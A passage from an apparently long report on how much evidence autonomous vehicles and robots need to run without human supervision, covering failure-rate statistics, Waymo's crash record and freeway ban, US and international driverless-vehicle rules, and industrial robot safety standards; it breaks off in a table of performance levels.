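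Such tests could also replace the guesses for *d* and *w* with measurements. A few hundred recorded faults would give a reasonable estimate of *d*. A small *w* would take longer to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that agents spoil fewer than one correct act in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 test questions with no such errors. The imaginary fleet of 800 cars, which sends 2,400 requests an hour, could collect that many in about 26 days by adding one test for every 50 real requests. The World Economic Forum's article similarly argues that rules on oversight should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer.

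*The ironies of human factors* (2025) counters this pessimism by arguing that engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to remove or control, when few of their own solutions would work without it. Bainbridge similarly found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. A supervisor may be most valuable in situations that nobody foresaw, for which there is no alarm, drill or recorded test. The break-even calculation can include such cases only if somebody estimates how common and how serious they are, and a robot's past record is a poor guide to both.

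## Why good performance is not yet proof of safety

A company that wants to remove its supervisors has to show that the robot seldom fails without them. Its main evidence is usually a run of successes, which proves less than most people expect.

### What a perfect record rules out

Suppose a robot has completed *n* tasks without a failure, and that every task carries the same unknown chance of failure, *p*. The chance of success at one task is 1 − *p*, so the chance of a perfect run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the luckier the robot must have been. Statisticians commonly look for the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

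(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for *p* gives the exact 95 per cent upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For a long run of *n* tasks without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* is about 3. After 300 tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 per cent. The shortcut is too pessimistic for short runs. With eight successes it gives 37.5 per cent, while the exact formula gives 31 per cent.

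### Eight gallbladders

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team led from Johns Hopkins University, tested a surgical robot on eight pig gallbladders that it had not encountered in training. It succeeded with all eight without human intervention. Its failure rate may be very low, but the result is compatible with a rate as high as 31 per cent. A robot that failed one time in 12 would have about an even chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

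*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that each gallbladder required 17 steps, so the robot completed 136 steps in a row. That puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2.2 per cent per step. But an operation succeeds only if all 17 steps do, and that rate compounds to 31 per cent per operation. Counting the steps separately therefore gives no better evidence about the whole procedure.

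The robot also made mistakes. The project page for *SRT-H* shows it missing a grasp, overshooting with the clip applier, and in one case aiming a clip at two tubes instead of one. Each time, a planning model monitoring the camera images issued a correction, such as moving an arm to the right, and the robot recovered. It is reasonable to count these attempts as successes, since surgeons adjust their movements too, but the score of eight out of eight does not show how much the robot relied on corrections. The planning model identified whether a correction was needed with 95 per cent accuracy, but chose the right kind of correction only 70 per cent of the time.

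The 31 per cent bound applies only to more trials of the same sort. The organs were dead tissue on a bench, with no bleeding and no breathing patient, and people loaded the clips and changed the tools. The robot did only the clipping and cutting, which Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday was one of about three large parts of the operation. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would take 299 successes in a row. Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so even a 1 per cent failure rate would mean about 7,000 failures.

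### How far a car must drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to cars, treating each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, so they concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release.

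Fleets are much larger now. Google's test cars had taken six years to drive 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reported more than four million miles a week in early 2026, so it now covers the same distance in just over two days. At that pace it would complete 275 million miles in about 69 weeks. Those miles would count as a single test only if the software and the roads stayed the same.

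By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, which is almost the required distance. However, there were deaths during those miles. L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. The Dallas crash happened in August, after the count ended. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

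A fleet that has had fatal crashes must drive farther than one that has had none to demonstrate the same level of safety. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for fleets with up to ten fatal crashes, and argues that the bell-curve formulas in earlier studies are inaccurate for such small numbers. With an exact calculation for rare events, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 6.3 after two fatal crashes, and the required distance rises to about 578 million miles. Given the miles Waymo has driven, its rate could be as high as 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate.

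Counting only crashes that Waymo caused would reduce the number to zero and the upper bound to 1.1, almost exactly the national rate. But a fair benchmark would then also have to exclude human drivers who were not at fault, which would lower it. The national rate is only a rough comparison anyway, because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths rather than the vehicles involved.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo would need about 42 years to drive that far at its present pace, and even longer to reach 96 deaths if its cars are safer than human drivers.

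Testing can show that a system is dangerous much sooner than it can show that one is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Independent tests like this can keep a bad system off the road. A good result would be weaker evidence, because testers can include only situations that they have thought of or that their simulator generates.

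### Waymo's safety record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same mileage gives far better evidence about them. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026:

| Severity of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
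|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo shows its intervals only as bars on a chart. The intervals in the table come from the crash counts implied by its percentages. They leave out any uncertainty in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

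The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts any crash in which something touched its car, regardless of fault. It also raises the human figure for injuries, because people don't report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

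Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, but they published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can check the crash counts against NHTSA's public reports. The figure for serious injuries is the most fragile because Waymo includes a crash only once a police report confirms its severity. Two late reports would raise the number of such crashes to five and lower the reduction to 91 per cent.

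Outside studies have found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined roughly 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The 68 per cent reduction apparently covers a broader class of crashes than those with injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. Bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

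Critics mainly dispute the choice of human benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, but a robotaxi often replaces a taxi. The New York campaign group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program therefore compared Waymo with the city's for-hire drivers. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion article that attacks their report, gives the figures. Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.15 for the for-hire fleet. But its rate of crashes involving death or serious injury was about 50 per cent higher, with three in 220 million miles against the fleet's 16 in 1.75 billion.

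Three crashes are too few to support a conclusion, and the report acknowledges that the true rates may be similar. New York's for-hire rate is less than a twentieth of the human rate in Waymo's comparison, so the two sides probably also count serious injuries differently. Still, the dispute shows that Waymo's advantage over average drivers may not extend to professional ones, at least for the most serious crashes.

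The mileage is strong evidence that, on surface streets in five metropolitan areas and with remote agents on call, Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver there. It does not yet show that they reduce deaths, and Waymo agrees that it has driven too little to establish this. Waymo instead cites simulations in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The mileage also cannot establish how safe the cars are on freeways, in snow or without remote agents, or how safe any other company's cars are.

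### What an average can hide

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for each. But every update changes the system that produced the record. If Waymo released a major update every eight weeks, each version would drive about 32 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 9.4 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the national rate. Injuries would provide a quicker check, since human drivers would have about 120 injury crashes over the same distance. The earlier record remains relevant because most of the software usually stays the same, but someone has to judge how much of the record still applies. Waymo relies on separate tests before each release.

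Good performance in one place also doesn't prove safety in another. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, and none of the five areas has much snow. In Atlanta, Waymo reports no serious crashes, a 100 per cent reduction, but over only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two over that distance, and would have none by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

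A good average can also hide a fault that recurs in one kind of situation. Suppose a fleet crashes 82 per cent less often than human drivers on 99 per cent of its miles, but ten times as often as they do on the other 1 per cent, which pass through roadworks. Its overall crash rate would still be 72 per cent below the human one.

Waymo's results vary in this way too, though less dramatically. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96 per cent below the human figure, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48 per cent below it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines accounts of 78 crashes that involved an injury or a deployed airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Most of the 78 crashes were probably not Waymo's fault. When its cars did contribute,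 they had usually stopped somewhere they shouldn't have.

In one of these cases, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV pulled out to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the company's rules would exclude the crash from the comparison even if it had happened on a city street. The same rules apply to human drivers, but a car that often stops in odd places would benefit more from them.

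Crash statistics also leave out dangerous mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. They exclude the times Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses without a collision, and the freeway construction zone case that led California to act.

### Why home robots are harder to judge

A count of accidents means little without a measure of exposure, and for cars the obvious measure is miles driven. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the L.A. Times, but the company had also put many more cars on the road.

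Household robots have no agreed equivalent. Engineers could count hours, chores or time spent near a person, and each would give a different rate. A robot that spends most of the day on its charger accumulates many safe hours, and for a robot such as NEO, engineers would also have to exclude the hours when an employee was controlling it. There is also no established human baseline, such as the number of injuries people cause per thousand loads of laundry. Manufacturers do not appear to publish incidents in nearly as much detail as NHTSA requires for automated cars.

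Even for cars, it is hard to match incidents to the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but the miles are all from California, while the incidents come from several places and include near misses. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. The same method could show whether dropping things or bumping into people makes up an unusually large share of household robots' accidents, but not how often either happens.

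Suppose engineers settled on hours as the unit, and a company wanted to show that its robot seriously injures somebody less than once in a million hours. By the rule of three, it would need three million hours without such an injury. A thousand robots working four hours a day would take a little over two years to reach that total, provided the company didn't significantly change the software or the chores in the meantime.

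### Supervision as a substitute for proof

A supervisor lets a company put a robot to work before anyone has shown that it is safe on its own. If the supervisor can catch most of the robot's failures, the company and the regulator can tolerate much more uncertainty about the robot itself. It is therefore sensible to keep a supervisor until the robot has been shown to be safe without one, even if it already is.

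But as Koopman argued about remote assistants, the resulting record belongs to the robot and the supervisor together. How little it shows about the robot alone depends on *d*, the share of faults that the supervisor catches. A perfect record over *n* miles limits only the faults that get past the supervisor, so the bound on the robot's own fault rate is

3 / (*n*(1 − *d*))

If safety operators catch 90 per cent of the faults that would otherwise kill someone, then 275 million miles without a death show only that the software alone would cause fewer than about 11 deaths per 100 million miles. Proving the software as safe as human drivers would take 2.75 billion such miles. If nobody has measured the share of faults that operators catch, the record sets no useful limit at all, because a supervisor who caught every fault could prevent deaths even with a very unsafe robot.

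Kalra and Paddock describe how developers study each takeover afterwards to work out what the car would have done if the operator hadn't intervened, and whether it would have crashed. This can turn every intervention into evidence about the software. But the developers have to guess how other drivers would have reacted, and they learn nothing about faults that neither the operator nor the software noticed.

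Waymo credits remote assistance with part of its ability to grow safely. To find out how much its cars still need that help, it could record what the software would have done without each answer and compare that with the answer given. It could then stop asking the questions on which the software was nearly always right, starting with those where a mistake would cause only a delay. But to find out how a robot performs without help, someone eventually has to run it without help and accept some risk.

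### The cost of waiting for certainty

Keeping driverless cars off the road until the evidence is conclusive will also lead to more deaths if they are already safer than human drivers. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. Waymo cites a modelling study in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The study is by RAND, the research organisation that published Kalra and Paddock's work.

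Waymo's cars had 55 fewer serious crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had. The service covers four million miles a week, so suspending it for a year would lead to about 42 more serious crashes if people drove all those miles themselves.

Robotaxis that injure fewer people per mile than human drivers might still not reduce injuries overall. In Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026), the journalist David Zipper warns that robotaxis could lead people to make more car trips or to give up public transport. By Waymo's injury figures, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before they caused a net increase in injuries. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey replaces no driving, so it only adds risk. Streetsblog also reports that road deaths in San Francisco went from 26 in 2023 to 27 in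 2025. This is poor evidence either way, since Waymo's cars drive only a small share of the city's miles.

The argument that caution causes deaths also depends on the machine already being safer, which is the point in dispute. Waymo has good evidence of this for injuries on city streets, but a company with only a million unsupervised miles does not, and it cannot use Waymo's record as evidence for its own machine. A household robot that folds laundry may not prevent any deaths, so delaying it may only inconvenience people.

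Even where the argument against delay succeeds, it supports letting the machine work, not removing all human supervision. Keeping a few remote agents causes very little delay. A safety operator in every car may slow a fleet's growth, so the argument is strongest against that form of supervision, but only after the software has built up a convincing record without it.

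## Road rules that require, waive or restore a human driver

A company with a good safety record still needs permission to run its vehicles without drivers. In the United States, federal regulators set standards for how vehicles are built, while each state decides who or what may drive on its roads. A federal standard may require a brake pedal, which a company can fit and leave unused, but a state permit may require a person in the driver's seat, whom the company has to pay for every hour the car is on the road.

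### Standards that assume pedals and mirrors

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA publishes, and the agency checks compliance afterwards. Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, contrasts this with Europe, where a vehicle needs type approval before it can carry passengers.

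Several of the standards assume that somebody is driving. The one for car brakes requires a foot control, and another requires mirrors that let the driver see behind the car. But none of them requires a person in the driver's seat, so Waymo can comply by adding its sensors and software to ordinary cars. Its taxis carry a steering wheel and pedals that nobody uses, which wastes some space and money.

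A manufacturer that wants to leave the controls out can apply for an exemption, for example by showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. An exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. That is enough for a service in one or two cities, but at that rate Waymo would have needed nearly two years to deploy its present fleet of 4,488. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to raise the limit in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed the bill.

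The agency can also rewrite the standards, as it did in 2022 when it changed its crash-protection rules to cover vehicles without steering wheels. It is now revising the standards for parts such as brake pedals and mirrors to remove what it calls "unnecessary barriers" to purpose-built robotaxis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. Stanciuc reports that the Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for automated vehicles. Until it adopts that change, a manufacturer that omits the pedal needs either an exemption or a good argument that the standard doesn't apply.

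### Zoox asked first and Tesla launched first

Zoox chose to operate under an exemption, and the one it described in its letter to Markey covered demonstrations. In the summer of 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox the first commercial exemption of its kind, which lets the company charge for rides in Las Vegas in a vehicle with no driver's controls.

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin on September 3, 2026, in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It told NHTSA that it had certified all the vehicles as compliant, and it had announced no exemption. On September 4 the agency opened an inquiry, called an audit query, into an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs, of which Texas had registered 45. Investigators want to see the technical data behind the certification and find out whether Tesla assumed that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

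Tesla's position may depend on that assumption. Stanciuc writes that the Cybercab does not meet the brake pedal requirement. If so, Tesla's certificate is hard to reconcile with the requirement unless it applies only to cars that a person drives. If NHTSA rejects that reading, it can demand a recall, and Tesla can't add a pedal with a software update. The inquiry has not stopped the service, which Tesla has since extended to Dallas.

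Tesla therefore gained time and avoided the limit of 2,500, while Zoox gained legal certainty. If the brake pedal rule disappears soon, the risk Tesla took will probably have been worthwhile, and other companies will have less reason to apply first.

Neither case is about how well the software drives. NHTSA is examining the Cybercab as a vehicle. Federal standards still contain an outdated requirement for a pedal, but none requires a driverless car to show that it can handle a junction or a school bus before it goes into service. The agency can investigate and order recalls once something has gone wrong.

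### California's three stages

California checks driving skill in advance, through a series of permits. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and finally applies to deploy, which means running a public service. According to a background paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, and six have received one to test without. Three have received a permit to deploy with no human driver, and one of these, Cruise, later lost it.

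This probably explains much of why Tesla keeps safety drivers in its Californian taxis but not in those in Dallas.

California adopted a thorough revision of these rules on April 28, 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the main changes. A company must now complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage for cars and other light vehicles, or 500,000 miles for heavy ones.

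The 50,000 miles required for cars is too short a distance to prove much. Waymo's taxis together cover it in about two hours. According to the figures Waymo uses for human drivers, they are in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A system ten times worse than that would still have about a 15 per cent chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The requirement will stop a very unsafe system, but the decision to approve a system has to rest on something else.

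That is meant to be the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what it must contain. For driverless vehicles, it must cover remote assistance: what triggers a request, how fast staff respond, what they can see, how the company trains them, and the average and maximum connection delays. The company must also describe how it tested that its operations still work with such delays. The DMV can therefore demand answers that some companies did not give Markey.

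California's regulations define remote assistants and remote drivers much as SAE does, except that a remote assistant may also tell a vehicle that it needs to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. The state sets licensing and training requirements for both jobs. A late draft of the deployment rules applied these requirements to vehicles in public service as well as test vehicles.

Other changes deal with problems that earlier incidents exposed:

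- Police can issue a notice to the company when its car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to fine.
- Emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.
- Companies must report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck.
- The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or weather conditions.

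Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said California's new DMV rules gave companies "a clear, workable path", according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that has invested in a safety case may well prefer a demanding permit to an unpredictable ban.

### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. The first known trouble with roadworks came in April 2026, when one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to improve how the cars responded to closures.

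On May 18, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in a Bay Area construction zone. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Elliot Slade and his fiancée rode through a construction zone in a Waymo that month. He said the car sped up as they passed warning signs and flashing lights, and that he thought they were going to die, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

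Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a human driver. New software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote assistants could do more if a car entered a zone anyway.

Freeway driving began to resume on June 25, and all the cars had the new software by June 29. Passengers returned to the freeway on July 29, in Phoenix first, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The same article notes that, at the time of the recall, federal data listed only four incidents involving Waymo's cars on or near Phoenix freeways, none of them in a construction zone, so this fault had not shown up in the data.

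Despite the fix, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco by driving briefly onto the shoulder. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

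Waymo responded by narrowing the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, so that they would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, on November 9, three more cars drove through coned-off sections, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports.

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. The department said the cars posed an "imminent hazard". The April rules define this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the regulator restricts operations before it finishes investigating, so the department could act without waiting for an injury.

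Waymo stressed that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and called them largely isolated. But 11 entries without a collision are too few to show that collisions are rare. By the exact formula for a run without failures, they are compatible with a collision rate as high as 24 per cent per entry. The incidents were not very isolated either, since at least 18 of the 24 entries that Waymo reported in April, May and the autumn fell on four days. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet all run the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, those that follow may well do the same.

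It would also help to know how many closures the cars handled correctly over the same period. If they met thousands, 11 failures is a low rate, though it may still be too high where people are working on foot a few feet from traffic.

Remote assistance was poorly suited to this fault, because nothing triggers a request for help when the software doesn't recognise a construction zone. A safety operator would probably have done much better, because cones and closure signs are easy to see and leave more than a second or two to react. According to Infobae, road workers' groups and transport unions also say that crews often rely on eye contact with a driver to avoid accidents.

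The order effectively restored that operator. It applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, which leaves the company testing with specialists behind the wheel. This doesn't bring back the paid service, because California's testing rules forbid companies to charge the public for rides in test vehicles. Waymo's taxis now keep to surface streets, which could make trips in California longer and more expensive, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

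On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for that fault on November 6. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November. For now it keeps the cars off freeways.

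The DMV will lift its order when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. It has not published a numerical standard for the cars to meet. Showing that they meet even a modest one, such as failing at fewer than one road closure in 100, would take about 300 closures in a row without a mistake, so Waymo will probably have to stage many of them on a test track.

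### Trucks and the warning triangles

A federal rule requires the driver of a truck stopped on the shoulder to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the farthest goes about 200 feet behind the truck. A truck with no one aboard cannot do this, so a company that followed the rule would need a person in every cab, or a crew within ten minutes of every point on the route.

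Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, applied in 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, refused in December 2024, and Aurora sued. In 2026 the agency granted an exemption that lets carriers with Level 4 trucks use cab-mounted beacons, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Aurora then announced plans to have another 200 driverless trucks running by the end of the year, and 30,000 by 2030.

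Todd Spencer, the president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which publishes *Land Line*, called this a relaxation of safety standards that "should alarm all highway users". His members compete with driverless trucks, but the triangles do have a purpose. A triangle 200 feet behind a truck gives a driver approaching at 65 mph about two seconds of warning, even when a bend hides the truck. A bright beacon on the cab may be visible from much farther away on a straight road. The sensible way to compare them is to measure how soon approaching drivers slow down or change lanes. If the beacon works as well, the old rule required a human unnecessarily.

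Aurora has also kept people in its trucks when no regulator required it. It began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which built the trucks, had asked for one because they contained prototype parts. Aurora said its system could drive safely without the observer, and that the observer would not operate the truck.

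If Aurora was right, the observer was there to reassure PACCAR, the manufacturer. A crash involving one of its trucks would have damaged PACCAR's reputation whatever the cause. But PACCAR may also have really doubted the parts. Aurora's statement was about its own driving system, and such a system can be ready to operate with nobody in the cab before the rest of the truck is.

California was stricter, and until April 2026 it prohibited automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, partly because of pressure from labour groups, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. The governor vetoed a bill against heavy driverless trucks in 2023, as Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters, but the DMV kept its own prohibition while it wrote new rules.

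Companies can now apply to test heavy trucks, starting with a safety driver. Twenty trucks each driving 550 miles a day would complete the 500,000 miles for one stage in about six and a half weeks, so mileage alone should not delay a well-funded company for long.

### Who must be reachable in other countries

Some countries' laws provide for a remote human supervisor. Germany passed such a law in 2021. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 does so in part, although the government has yet to bring the whole act into force. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries use to approve cars, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation that includes vehicles with no driver on board. China relies on ministry guidelines and local rules, such as those Shenzhen adopted in 2022.

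| Rules | Who must be reachable | What that person can do | Who answers in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A "technical supervisor", who need not be in the vehicle | Approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, and switch the system off | The vehicle's keeper compensates victims regardless of fault |
| Britain | A "user-in-charge" in the vehicle or, if there is none, a licensed operator | The user takes over on request; the operator oversees the trip and deals with problems | The authorised company answers for how the car drives; insurers pay victims first |
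| UN Regulation No. 157 | A driver in the seat | Take over on request; otherwise the car stops itself | National law decides |
| China | A remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis | Deal with emergencies from a distance | In Shenzhen, the vehicle's owner or manager, who can then claim against the manufacturer |
| California | Remote staff who meet state requirements | Advise the car or tell it to stop; remote drivers may also steer and brake | The company receives the notice when its car breaks a traffic law |

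Germany's rule is the clearest example of a legal requirement that could outlast the technical need. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor until parliament changes the law, however good the software becomes. But the supervisor does not have to watch continuously, so one person can look after several vehicles and the requirement costs little. China's fixed ratio is more likely to become a burden.

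British law holds the company more responsible than the human. Somebody who lets an authorised car drive itself is immune from prosecution for most of what the car does wrong, so the person in the seat isn't there to take the blame. Making responsibility this clear has caused delays, as Waymo's wait in London shows.

### Whether the rules are too strict or too late

The warning-triangle rule best supports the complaint that rules hold back capable machines. Until the exemption, it in effect required a person on board or nearby for reasons unrelated to driving. The brake pedal requirement is a weaker example than companies suggest, since Waymo has built the largest American robotaxi service with cars that comply. The standard mostly raises the cost of purpose-built vehicles, and the limit of 2,500 slows their production.

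California's ban on heavy autonomous trucks also fits the complaint in one respect: it forbade even tests, which prevented companies from collecting the local evidence that might have justified lifting it. That doesn't mean the trucks were safe enough to run with nobody aboard. Aurora could collect evidence in Texas instead, where it had an observer in the driver's seat for part of the time.

In two cases, American law let companies start operating before the government had settled the rules. The Cybercab carried the public before the regulator had decided whether it was legal, and remote assistance still has no federal standard.

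The freeway case supports neither complaint very well. California had a permit system, a definition of imminent hazard and the power to restrict one kind of road, and it used them within a week of the Burlingame incident. If it acted late, that was because it had let the cars return after the May incidents without a convincing test of the repair. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions", so the department knew about the fault. A better rule would have required Waymo, before its cars carried passengers on freeways again, to show with a person behind the wheel that they could get past closed lanes.

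On that kind of road the cars still needed a driver, so the order is evidence that Waymo had removed one too early, even though the fleet's average record on city streets was very good. The order does not show that supervision outlasts the need for it.

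## Safety rules for robots in factories, farms and homes

Factory owners can usually fence off a robot so that people can't reach it while it moves, which isn't possible with a robotaxi on a public road. Fencing is why industrial arms can work safely with nobody watching them, as they have for decades. Many of these arms can't detect a person, and one swinging a heavy casting across its cell could easily kill somebody.

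### How a robot can be safe with nobody watching

Engineers start with a *risk assessment*. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, requires manufacturers to work out how people will use a machine and may predictably misuse it, identify the hazards, and estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be. Manufacturers must then design out the hazards or, where that is impossible, reduce the risks with guards and protective devices.

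ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, takes the same approach. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, because an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife.

The simplest safeguard is a fence with an interlocked gate. Opening the gate stops the robot arm, which can't restart until somebody closes the gate and resets the system.

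*Separation monitoring* replaces the fence with scanners that stop the robot before anyone can touch it. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to brake. In that half second the person covers 0.8 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it brakes and about 0.2 metres while braking. So the scanners must trigger the stop when the two are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement error. A slower arm stops sooner, so people can come closer to it.

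*Force limiting* lets a robot touch people, but too gently to injure them. ISO's limit for steady force on the chest or the hand is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and ISO allows roughly twice that in a brief impact. The limit for the face is less than half as high.

None of these safeguards relies on a supervisor. European law also requires most machines to have an emergency stop, but only as a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer can't leave out the fence just because someone will be there to press the stop button.

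### What a performance level means

An interlock or a scanner performs a *safety function*, which engineers normally keep separate from the software that runs the task. The safety function has its own controller, which can stop the arm whatever the main software commands. A robot can therefore be safe without being good at its job. An arm that fails at three tasks out of four, as the robots in *Recova* did before anyone corrected them, can still be safe behind a working interlock.

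The safety function itself has to be very reliable. Another standard, ISO 13849, grades it from *a* to *e* by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not protect somebody who needed it:

| Performance level | At most one dangerous failure in | Equivalent in continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 hours | About 1 year |
| b | 100,000 hours | About 11 years |
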